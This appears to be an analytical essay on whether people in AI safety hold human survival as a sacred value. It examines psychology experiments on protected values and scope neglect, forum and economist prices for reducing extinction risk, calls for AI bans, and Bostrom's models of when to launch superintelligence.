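People who call an act unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" may not have thought about very great benefits. Baron and Leshner tested this. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, including cutting down an old-growth forest and exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. On average, the students called 57% of them unacceptable whatever the benefit. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of a large enough benefit. They succeeded about half the time, but only about a tenth of the absolute answers changed as a result.

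A later experiment with 63 people added a control group. When people had to look for counterexamples to only half the items, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed at about 46% on the rest. Altogether, people reconsidered 51 absolute answers and gave up 17. In another 16 cases, they described a benefit that would justify the act but then repeated that no benefit could.

Most of the counterexamples were also trade-offs that a sacred value allows, such as sacrificing one species to save several, or some lives to save more. Accepting such a tragic trade-off does not show that a person would accept money. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", but this seems too strong a summary, since people kept two thirds of their answers when challenged.

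The description better fits their sixth experiment, in which forty-nine people played a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms ranging from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Some said they would approve the wheat only if there was no chance of a given harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these people still approved the wheat 43% of the time, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten. In a seventh experiment, people with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance of harm more than half the time.

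Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat such low probabilities as zero. That would explain how someone can sincerely call a value absolute and then accept a tiny risk to it. It is hard to guess whether people in AI safety would do the same, because many of them habitually calculate expected deaths, and a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to about 800.

### Prices for a hundredth of a percentage point

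Many donors and researchers in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. Its members compare causes openly, and some have put a price on reducing extinction risk. In November 2021 a forum user called Linch asked how many dollars the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points (one basis point). The replies to *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) included the following prices.

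| Who proposed it | Price of one basis point | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter | $25 million to $50 million | What safety work could lose without serious damage |
| Linch | $100 million, or $300 million if urgent | Extrapolation from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding |
| A commenter | $154 million | Losing $2 billion of the movement's $50 billion would raise the risk from 10% to 10.13% |
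| A commenter | $1 billion | A "very rough gut estimate" |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | 700,000 expected lives at $5,000 each |
| Ajeya Cotra, as Linch read her | $20 billion | A floor, based on research into faster responses to new pathogens |
| A commenter | $70 billion to $100 trillion | The value of all future years, at various discount rates |

The highest price is four million times the lowest, mostly because people were answering different questions. The prices up to about $1 billion are estimates of what a movement with some $50 billion can buy, and anyone who knows of a cheaper way to reduce risk should refuse to pay more. The $100 trillion is what a planner in charge of all the world's money should pay if she valued future years almost as much as the present one. One commenter pointed out to Linch that total willingness to pay and the effect of an extra dollar "are different things".

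Such a price is weak evidence about whether someone holds survival sacred. The commenter who proposed $154 million also wrote that a basis point is worth far more than the output of the entire world economy, and that in an adequate world all our efforts would go into preventing existential risk. Someone who held survival sacred could say all of this, because the commenter set the price by assuming that the money would otherwise go to other ways of reducing risk, so the choice is between one reduction in risk and another.

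Khorton's price is more informative, because $5,000 is roughly what it costs to save a life through the most effective health charities. If reducing extinction risk by one basis point cost more than $3.5 billion, the same money would save more people living today if it went to those charities. Someone else replied that killing eight billion people may be much more than twice as bad as killing four billion, which would raise the price without making it infinite. Khorton is comparing lives with other lives, so even someone who would be offended by an offer of cash could see the choice as a tragic trade-off.

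*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the same method with a smaller unit. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. With eight billion people alive, averting one saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, which comes to $40 million at $5,000 a life. The post then estimates what one more career in AI safety achieves. If 10,000 people contributed equally to cutting the risk by ten percentage points, each career would avert about ten microdooms. If 100,000 people could cut it by twenty points, with diminishing returns, a career begun now would avert 49.

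The post calls these models extremely naive, and one reader objected that GiveWell, which evaluates health charities, deliberately avoids taking such speculative estimates literally. People who disagree about the value of the future can use microdooms to compare safety projects without saying what a microdoom is worth in dollars. Using the unit therefore does not show that a person would accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for money.

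Some people say when they would leave the cause, which is better evidence that they weigh survival against other goods. In another forum debate, someone who considered AI risk the better cause at ordinary estimates of the risk guessed that if the chance of AI doom were only about 1 in 10,000, working on it would do about as much good as earning money to give to GiveWell's top charities. On this view, malaria should come first below that threshold, whereas someone who held survival sacred would have no threshold.

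These writers all chose to answer Linch's request for a number. People who found the idea improper had no reason to reply, so we can't tell from the thread how many of them there were. Linch also asked about grants, and someone who names a price for reducing risk would not necessarily accept more risk for money. The commenter with the lowest price came closest to testing this. They first thought of $50 million, then asked themselves whether they would take that much from existing safety work to reduce risk by a basis point, and halved the figure. But that money was still for reducing existential risk. To test whether survival is a sacred value, Linch would have had to ask whether they would let a company add a basis point of risk in exchange for higher wages or cheaper goods.

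### Economists' prices

Charles Jones, a growth economist, has studied something much closer to that trade. His papers give a standard for comparison, because his answers come from ordinary assumptions about how people value income and life. They do not show how people committed to AI safety think, since he writes as an economist rather than a campaigner.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to run it before shutting it down for good. The growth rate divided by the yearly risk is 10, and another year of growth is worth the risk as long as this ratio exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans that value is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra income.

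How fast this value rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the value rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, and the chance that everyone has died is about one in three. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, society stops after about four and a half years, after running about a 4% risk of extinction. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives as well as raising their incomes.

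A one-in-three chance of extinction would appal most people in AI safety, and the example is not a recommendation to accept it. But even in the cautious version, a large enough gain justifies some risk of extinction, so caution alone doesn't show that someone treats survival as sacred. A safety researcher who accepted a 4% risk, or even a 0.004% risk, in return for a large rise in living standards would still be trading survival against money.

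In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk would be justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

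By his figures, Americans' ordinary choices about risky jobs and safety equipment imply a value of around $10 million per death prevented. At that rate, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 to each American and about $340 billion to the country, more than three thousand times Linch's forum price of $100 million. Linch's price reflects how little money the movement has and how cheaply it hopes to reduce the risk, and evidently doesn't mean that Linch values survival less than the average American does.

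### Arguments over a year's delay

Safety advocates also disagree about how much progress to give up. On the simple calculation, someone who counts only people alive today should accept a one-year delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.76 percentage points. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has criticised a version of this rule that rounds the figure to 1%. He argues that if humanity took a 1% chance of extinction every year for faster progress, it would more likely than not be extinct within a century. The cumulative chance would be about 63%.

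Another participant replied that nobody would face this choice every year, because few similar gambles would remain once people had superintelligence. They thought that even someone who counted only the living should probably favour delaying superintelligence by about ten years and using weaker AI under human control in the meantime. They saw only around a 7% chance that the world would be even this cautious. If this participant is right, the dispute over future people has little effect on what safety advocates should demand now, though it does affect whether they should support the much longer pauses that some of them want.

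Habryka gives a good deal of weight to future people and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He also thinks it is a virtue to be clear about which assumptions one's recommendations depend on. He said that if he did not care about the future, he would support less slowing down and would come to see some measures he now favours as harmful. An absolutist about survival would have no reason to concede this, because her refusal to weigh extinction risk against other goods would not depend on how many people might live later.

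One participant in the same discussion came closer to refusing the trade-off. They denied that anyone had to choose between AI and longer lives, since the roughly $200 billion that companies were spending on AI each year could go directly into research on ageing, with practically no risk of extinction. Habryka doubted that the money would achieve as much there. The two disagreed about medical research, and settling that would not show whether the first participant would accept a small risk of extinction if ageing research failed.

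### Bans and the conditions for lifting them

Demands for a ban are the most visible evidence that some people refuse to weigh extinction risk against money or progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* published in 2023, calls for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train an AI system, with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". Yudkowsky argues that countries that agree to the limit should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wants diplomats to state that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

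The ban's absolute wording rules out exceptions for particular actors, but not for every possible benefit. Yudkowsky adds in the same article that, if he were free to write the laws, he might allow one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop it at once if it complicated the ban. So he does see medical progress as a reason for an exception, though a weaker one than the need for a simple rule. Refusing all exceptions also has a practical purpose, because each government would otherwise claim one for itself.

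A call for a ban is better evidence of its supporters' values when it includes terms for ending the ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Scientists can agree that something is safe without believing that the risk is zero, so a signatory who takes these terms at face value would accept some risk once they were met. But the statement gives no figure for acceptable risk, and an absolutist could sign it in the belief that scientists will never reach that consensus. The requirement for public buy-in also suits people who object mainly to the lack of consent.

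Yudkowsky and Soares also want a ban by treaty. The institute where they work has published a draft agreement whose title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence. The word implies that there could be a right time to create it, which fits their view that humanity should build it eventually. Like the October statement, the draft leaves open how much risk would be acceptable then. If they insisted on no risk, the ban would be permanent in practice, because no one can rule out every mistake in a proof about a complicated machine.

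The protest group Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban AI smarter than humans because, it says, nobody could ever prove that such AI would stay safe. Of the organised demands, this comes closest to refusing any risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. But the group's reason is partly about what science can prove, so the demand does not show how its members would respond to a risk known to be tiny.

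### Yudkowsky on how many may die

The *Time* article led to the most quoted example of someone in AI safety weighing lives against human survival. A Twitter user reminded Yudkowsky that he had raised the prospect of nuclear war, and asked how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) He replied that enough people would have to survive close together to form "a viable reproductive population", with some margin, and that they would need a lasting source of food. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

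Yudkowsky later deleted the tweet because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. He had not called for the use of nuclear weapons, and deleting the tweet for that reason is not the same as withdrawing the view. He has said that he opposes violence by individuals but would support police action or military force to uphold an international ban, as he would against laboratories that make more dangerous viruses. He has also argued that a country prepared to bomb a data centre is safer if it says in advance what would make it do so.

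Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that nuclear deterrence already depends on a willingness to accept enormous numbers of deaths to stop an enemy from winning. Critics replied that threatening an outcome to prevent something is different from preferring that outcome, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be stating a preference. They also thought his near-certainty about AI was unjustified. Both objections are about whether he is right, which is a separate question from what he values. The tweet supports two readings of his values.

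The first possible explanation is that Yudkowsky was comparing numbers of deaths. At the 99.5% chance of doom that Sigal Samuel reports for him, building AGI would kill an expected total of about 8.16 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive. A war that prevented it would therefore save lives on balance if more than about 41 million people survived. But Yudkowsky required only enough survivors to sustain a population, which is far fewer. So the lives of people now alive do not fully explain his answer. His reference to the stars suggests that he also valued what the survivors' descendants might achieve. Bostrom's calculation leads to the same conclusion.

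On the second reading, the survival of the species has absolute priority, and the number of individual deaths matters only when it threatens that survival. His answer fits this reading well, because he gave a condition for the species to continue and seemed to accept any number of deaths that still met it. A person who answered this way could hold the species sacred while trading individual lives, even billions of them. However, someone who believed in 10¹⁶ future lives would give the same answer, so the tweet is consistent with both readings.

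An earlier statement by Yudkowsky fits the first reading better. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people if it carried out one decisive engineering task, meaning one that would stop anyone else from building a more dangerous system. He was choosing between one risk of mass death and what he saw as a larger one, and people with sacred values can make that choice too. But he did not ask for zero risk, and he gave his terms for going ahead. Since neither statement involves money or convenience, they don't show how he would answer if a company offered him an ordinary benefit for a very small risk.

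## Insensitivity to how large the risk or the loss is

Someone who refuses every offer to add to extinction risk may still think a large added risk is worse than a small one. If she judges the two equally wrong, she shows the second marker, quantity insensitivity. In her view, adding risk is wrong because it breaks a rule, and a small increase breaks the rule as fully as a large one.

People also ignore quantity when no sacred value is involved, a failing known as scope neglect. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. By naming prices, these people showed they were willing to trade birds for money.

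Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, argues that people often base such judgements on how important something seems and ignore how much of it there is. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tested several explanations in 11 experiments. The results fitted better with the idea that the type of good is more prominent in people's minds than its quantity. They generally did not fit the ideas that people treat the question as a request for a donation, pay for a warm glow, or have a fixed budget for such causes. Few harms are more prominent than human extinction, so scope neglect alone could make answers about a 1% risk and a 10% risk look alike.

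Showing the same person both amounts helps distinguish scope neglect from a sacred value. Each of Desvousges's groups saw only one number. Someone who had neglected the number would probably say that 200,000 dead birds are worse than 2,000 after seeing both numbers, whereas someone with a sacred value should still call them equally wrong.

### What people say and what they choose

Most of the evidence linking protected values to quantity insensitivity comes from asking people directly whether quantity matters. *Protected Values* found the link, and Lim and Baron found it again in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. They add that protected values did not appear to come from posturing or simply from strong feelings. The link is weaker for the number of acts than for the amount of harm. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found only a weak tendency for people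 with protected values to ignore how many acts were involved.

When people have to choose, quantity matters more to them. In one of Baron and Spranca's experiments, people said how much they would pay to save endangered species at different chances of success. Those with a protected value for the species were less sensitive to the probability than others, but still somewhat sensitive.

Baron and Leshner found an even smaller difference in their seventh experiment. They asked 52 people about ten harms, such as clear-cutting a square mile of old-growth rainforest or letting a painting in a major museum decay. For each one, people said whether they would allow it if it happened once, five times, 25 times or 125 times, and at four different probabilities. People approved less often where they had a protected value, but as the harm grew or became more likely, their approval fell by a similar amount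 whether or not they had one. Only 29 people had protected values for some harms and ordinary values for others, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives reason to doubt a safety researcher who says all extinction risks are equally unacceptable, since she may well respond to their size when she makes a decision.

### How the question is put

In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) showed that the wording of the question can reverse the result. They gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. The other two involved famine relief and the exchange of one forest for another.

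Half the students first read that opening the dam would kill two species downstream, then stated the largest number of lost species at which they would still open it. Their score was that number divided by 20, the number of species that opening the dam would save. The researchers took a score of zero, which meant refusing to sacrifice even one species, as a sign of insensitivity to quantity. The other half said yes or no to opening the dam if it killed two, six, ten, 14 or 18 species, and their score was the highest proportion they accepted.

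Students with more protected values relevant to the dilemmas scored lower in the group that had to state a number (a correlation of −0.57) and higher in the group that answered the series of questions (0.38). Protected values on unrelated matters, such as late abortion, had no significant effect in either group, so the pattern does not seem to reflect a general preference for moral rules.

Bartels and Medin think that asking for a limit makes people consider whether they should act at all, while presenting a series of amounts suggests that some trade is normal and that the task is to get the best result. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price, but if she decides to sell, her respect for the heirloom may lead her to insist on the best price.

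A student who would open the dam at every number offered gets the highest score for sensitivity, but she may instead be following a fixed duty to rescue the 20 species and ignoring the numbers. Baron made this point to Bartels and Medin, who mention it in a footnote. It fits Tanner and Medin's evidence that protected values can include duties to act. All three dilemmas are also tragic trade-offs, of species against species, lives against lives or forest against forest, so they do not show how the students would have responded to trade-offs involving money.

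A survey of people in AI safety could easily run into the same problem. An open question such as "What is the largest added risk of extinction you would accept?" makes it easy to answer "none", while a list of risks from one in a billion to one in ten implies that one of them must be acceptable. Researchers would need to use both formats, each with different people, before calling anyone insensitive to quantity.

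### Probability, deaths, delay and benefit

Trade-offs over AI involve at least four quantities, and a person may respond to some of them and not to others.

- **The probability of extinction.** Someone may refuse a 1% risk but accept one in a billion.
- **The number of deaths.** Yudkowsky's deleted tweet suggests that he cared less about this than about whether the survivors could rebuild.
- **The length of a delay.** A campaigner may think a pause of one year and a pause of fifty years equally justified, or may want the shortest pause that would make AI safe.
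- **The size of the benefit forgone.** Giving up cheaper software is a smaller loss than giving up a cure for cancer, but someone who opposes a new system may treat them alike.

People can ignore one of these quantities because they take another very seriously. If an interviewer asked only about benefits, someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would look insensitive to quantity, even though her answers would follow from the size of that number.

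### The difference between nearly everyone and everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates the number of deaths from extinction itself. In a version of it reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues say that a person finds extinction "uniquely bad" if she chooses the second.

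The participants in the experiment were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and, later, 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Some participants read one of four altered versions. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in the second it made people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, and the fourth described that future as long and better than today in every way. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

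| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most ordinary people judged mainly by the number of people killed, unless the question drew their attention to the future. Most people concerned with existential risk found extinction uniquely bad without that prompt. This is one of the few direct comparisons between committed people and the public, but the committed group was small, and only 28 of them answered the question about the "deaths only" version. They came from an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, their average age was about 30, and only 14% were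 women. They were committed to reducing existential risk in general, which includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

Their answer can come from following the numbers closely, though it may look like indifference to them because it gives more weight to the smaller group of deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, killing 80% means about 6.6 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only about 1.6 billion, but those last deaths also prevent every future birth. Someone who counts future lives equally with present ones should find extinction uniquely bad if it would prevent more than about five billion future lives, assuming that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would have recovered fully. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is more than a million times the 6.6 billion deaths.

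Her answer should therefore depend on how long she expects humanity to last. Thorstad's 20% risk of catastrophe per century leaves only about four billion future lives. Extinction would then take about 5.6 billion more lives than the smaller catastrophe. That is less than 6.6 billion, so she should side with the majority of the public. If the risk per century were 1%, she could expect about 100 billion future lives and should find extinction uniquely bad.

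Someone who holds the human species sacred would also find extinction uniquely bad, but the length of the future would not matter to them. Schubert and colleagues did not test this with the committed group, because their second version made the future better and 86% of the group already judged extinction uniquely bad in the first. The rise to 95% was not statistically significant. Making the future worse would be more informative, for example by saying that the survivors would die out within a century anyway. This should change the answers of people who were counting future lives, but not of those who hold survival itself sacred.

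The zebra version suggests that people can value a species without adding up its future members. In Britain, nearly twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad for zebras as for humans, and few of them can have been counting future zebras. Schubert and colleagues explain that people feel less for individual zebras, so the immediate deaths distract them less from the loss of the species. But caring about a species as such does not make it sacred, and many of these people would presumably let some zebras die for enough money.

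### "Even a 1% chance is unacceptable"

A common argument in AI safety is that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This absolute-sounding claim is compatible with ordinary calculation, at least for short delays. In the year-of-delay calculation, a 1% risk means 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, while bringing superintelligence one year earlier could save about 62 million. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore refuse the risk for a gain of one year, but accept it for a gain of two, which could save about 124 million.

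The word "even" also implies a scale. A speaker who thought all risks were equally bad would have no reason to mention 1%, except that it is the smallest percentage most people use in conversation. She may mean only that she would object even if the risk were lower than Yudkowsky thinks. To find out whether she is insensitive to quantity, someone would have to ask her about 0.01%, one in a million and one in a billion. Häggström, for example, does not rule out taking a one-in-a-million risk.

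The public's stated thresholds are far higher than 1%. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among the Americans and 40% among the participants in China. Their median estimates of the actual risk, from any cause, were 5% and 15%. People can find a risk unacceptable without thinking its prevention should be society's highest priority, so these figures do not mean that the public would accept a 29% risk.

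The same study shows how much a strong statement can depend on the lack of alternatives. About 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another sample of 251 Americans to rank it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Someone who calls a 1% risk unacceptable may likewise be answering a question that involves no trade-offs.

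Coleman and colleagues also found that priorities can stay the same in people who clearly do not put survival above everything else. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of human extinction at which they would make it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. In proportion to the number of deaths, this threshold should have fallen much further. Even someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should require just a 0.012% chance of human extinction. Although the thresholds fell, how people prioritised extinction against healthcare, education and other issues did not change significantly.

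In a further experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences also had no significant effect on the threshold or on priorities, though it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, or that people did not know how to apply the training to extinction. Either way, priorities that don't change with the numbers are not enough to show that someone holds survival sacred.

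### Why support for a pause can be flat

A person's decision to support or oppose an AI pause changes only when her P(doom) crosses a threshold, so support that doesn't rise with P(doom) isn't necessarily a sign of a sacred value. Suppose that a one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth, whatever that risk is, and that without the pause, superintelligence would either kill everyone or save those who would have died that year. The table shows the pause's expected effects on people alive today and whether each of three people would support it. One counts only the living, another also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, and the third holds humanity's survival sacred and puts it above individual lives.

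| P(doom) | Lives the pause saves | Lives it costs | Counts the living | Counts future lives | Holds survival sacred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2 | 62 million | No | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 62 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 16 million | 61 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 82 million | 59 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 330 million | 50 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
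| 50% | 820 million | 31 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 1.5 billion | 6 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three give the same answer at any P(doom) from 5% to 90%, although the number of lives saved rises eighteenfold. The person who counts only the living changes her answer at about 3.6%. The person who counts future lives changes hers at about three in a hundred million, far below any figure that people in AI safety normally give. She differs from the person who holds survival sacred only below that point. A study of people whose P(doom) ranges from 5% to 90% could therefore find no relationship between their estimates and their support for a pause, even if all of them had calculated carefully.

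We learn more by asking how long a delay someone would accept than by asking whether she supports a pause. On the same simple assumptions, a person who counts only the living should accept a delay of at most about 17 months for this reduction in risk if her P(doom) is 5%, and about 26 years if it is 50%. If she wanted an equally long pause in both cases, she would not be following this calculation, though she might have other reasons, such as believing that safety research will take a fixed number of years.

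### What surveys of experts show

Testing any of this would require data on people's P(doom), the policies they support, and preferably how their support would change if the risk were much lower. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) covers a closely related subject. Field emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 responded. He asked when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% "eventually, but not soon", and 7% never.

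People who took the risks more seriously tended to want AGI later, which Field describes as one of the strongest correlations in his data. Safety researchers disagreed most firmly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Three quarters of the safety researchers wanted AGI eventually but not soon, and none chose "never", compared with 9% of academics. If safety researchers commonly refused to accept any risk of extinction, at least a few would probably want AGI never built.

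However, the survey included only ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and judging by the percentages, at most eight of them answered this question. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted took part, and he acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. His analysis uses agreement with statements about risk, not numerical estimates of P(doom), despite the paper's title. It shows that people who worry more are more likely to want to wait, but it doesn't show whether support for waiting levels off above some threshold, or what people would want if they thought the risk was one in a million.

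P(doom) alone also does not seem to explain why some people devote their careers to the problem. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% median from a survey of 80 extinction-risk experts that the paper cites. Yet most ordinary people with such estimates do not devote their careers to preventing extinction. Schubert and colleagues' results suggest that committed people differ from others more in how bad they think extinction would be than in how likely they think it is, though they could have learned that view by joining a movement that discusses future generations.

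A survey could ask committed people whether they would keep the same job and support the same policies if their P(doom) fell to 1%, then to one in 10,000, then to one in a million. The forum commenter who would rank AI safety level with malaria charities at about one in 10,000 has in effect answered the question about work. Someone whose answers never changed might be counting future lives rather than treating survival as sacred, so the survey would have to continue to one in a billion, and the respondent would have to believe that figure.

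## Outrage when someone states the trade-off

Unlike refusing a trade or ignoring its size, outrage is a response to the person who proposes it. Tetlock and colleagues divide outrage into harsh judgements of the proposer's character, feelings such as anger and contempt, and a wish to punish or shun them. The wish to punish can extend to people who tolerate the proposer. In a survey, they asked student activists about a student representative who refused to oppose funding for a campus group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. Activists who were more outraged by such sales also tended to be harsher on the representative, though only modestly (correlations of 0.29 and 0.36).

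People may also feel tainted by having considered the trade, and try to restore their own moral standing. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They asked the activists whether they would help a campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading a list of taboo trades and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 on a seven-point scale before the list and 5.6 after it. The order made no difference to libertarians, who thought the sales were a good idea, or to socialists, who also disliked many ordinary market transactions. The researchers acknowledge that the list may simply have made the campaign seem more necessary.

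### The hospital administrator

The same paper contains the best-known experiment on whether merely thinking about a trade causes outrage. Its 228 participants read about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In half the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend it on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the other half, there was one liver, and he had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after much thought. The versions also varied which option he chose, making eight in total, and each participant read one.

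The table shows average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7, based on ratings such as how immoral, unfair and disgusting the decision was.

| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Money or Johnny: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One child or the other (average of both outcomes) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

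Thinking for a long time counted against Robert when money was at stake, even if he saved Johnny, but it counted in his favour when he had to choose between two children. The outcome cannot explain the difference between 1.51 and 3.43, because Johnny gets his transplant in both cases.

The other measures followed a similar pattern. People were somewhat more inclined to punish Robert, by firing him or ending a friendship with him, when he weighed money against a life (3.01) than when he chose between lives (2.67). They were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign after reading about a long deliberation over money (5.33) than after reading about a quick one (4.46).

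However, a score of 3.43 is below the middle of the scale, so "outrage" is a strong word for what people felt about the man who thought hard and saved the child. In the slow version, he also found the decision very difficult, which suggests that he came close to choosing the money. Someone could think worse of him for that without believing that a child's life has no price, since they might only think this life was obviously worth more than a million dollars.

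### Anger at the question, the answer or the conduct

Suppose an economist publishes a calculation of how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth, and a safety researcher is furious. She could be furious about any of the following.

- **The question.** She thinks nobody should make such a calculation. She would be angry even if the economist had concluded that no added risk was worth accepting.
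- **The answer.** The economist concluded that a 5% risk is worth it, and she thinks that acting on this would kill people for too little. She would have welcomed a calculation that came out the other way.
- **The conduct.** The economist hid a payment from an AI company, or is helping to launch the system without asking anyone else. The same number from an honest bystander would not have bothered her.

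Only anger at someone for treating the trade-off as an open question is specific to sacred values. A person who weighs costs and benefits also has good reason to be angry at an answer that would get millions killed, and anyone can be angry at dishonesty. The case of the administrator who thinks for a long time and then saves Johnny comes closest to testing for the first kind of anger alone, because he gives the approved answer and people can object only to his deliberation.

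In a similar case in AI safety, Bostrom's 2003 paper counted the future lives lost to delay but still favored safety. The paper became, as Haggstrom puts it, part of the foundational literature of longtermism. If the question itself were forbidden, people committed to AI safety should instead have thought less of Bostrom for asking it. The comparison is imperfect because he weighed future lives against other future lives rather than against money, but it suggests that calculating what is lost through caution is not enough to cause outrage.

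### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In February 2026, Bostrom circulated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gave a much less welcome answer. It takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

The simplest model in Bostrom's paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch doesn't kill everyone, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 for never launching. Launching therefore raises life expectancy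 if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be a third (1 − 40/60).

It also depends on the alternative being never to launch, an assumption that most of the paper drops. The later models calculate how long to wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous and people keep dying. They assume that one person in 40 dies each year, to match the 40 years of remaining life, although the real rate is closer to one in 130. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. A higher starting risk would mean a longer wait for it to fall to the same 19%.

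Bostrom then adds more assumptions. The table applies them to this case, using his formulas and appendix tables. Each row keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Wait before launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
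| People dislike gambling with the years they have | 8.4 years | 21% |

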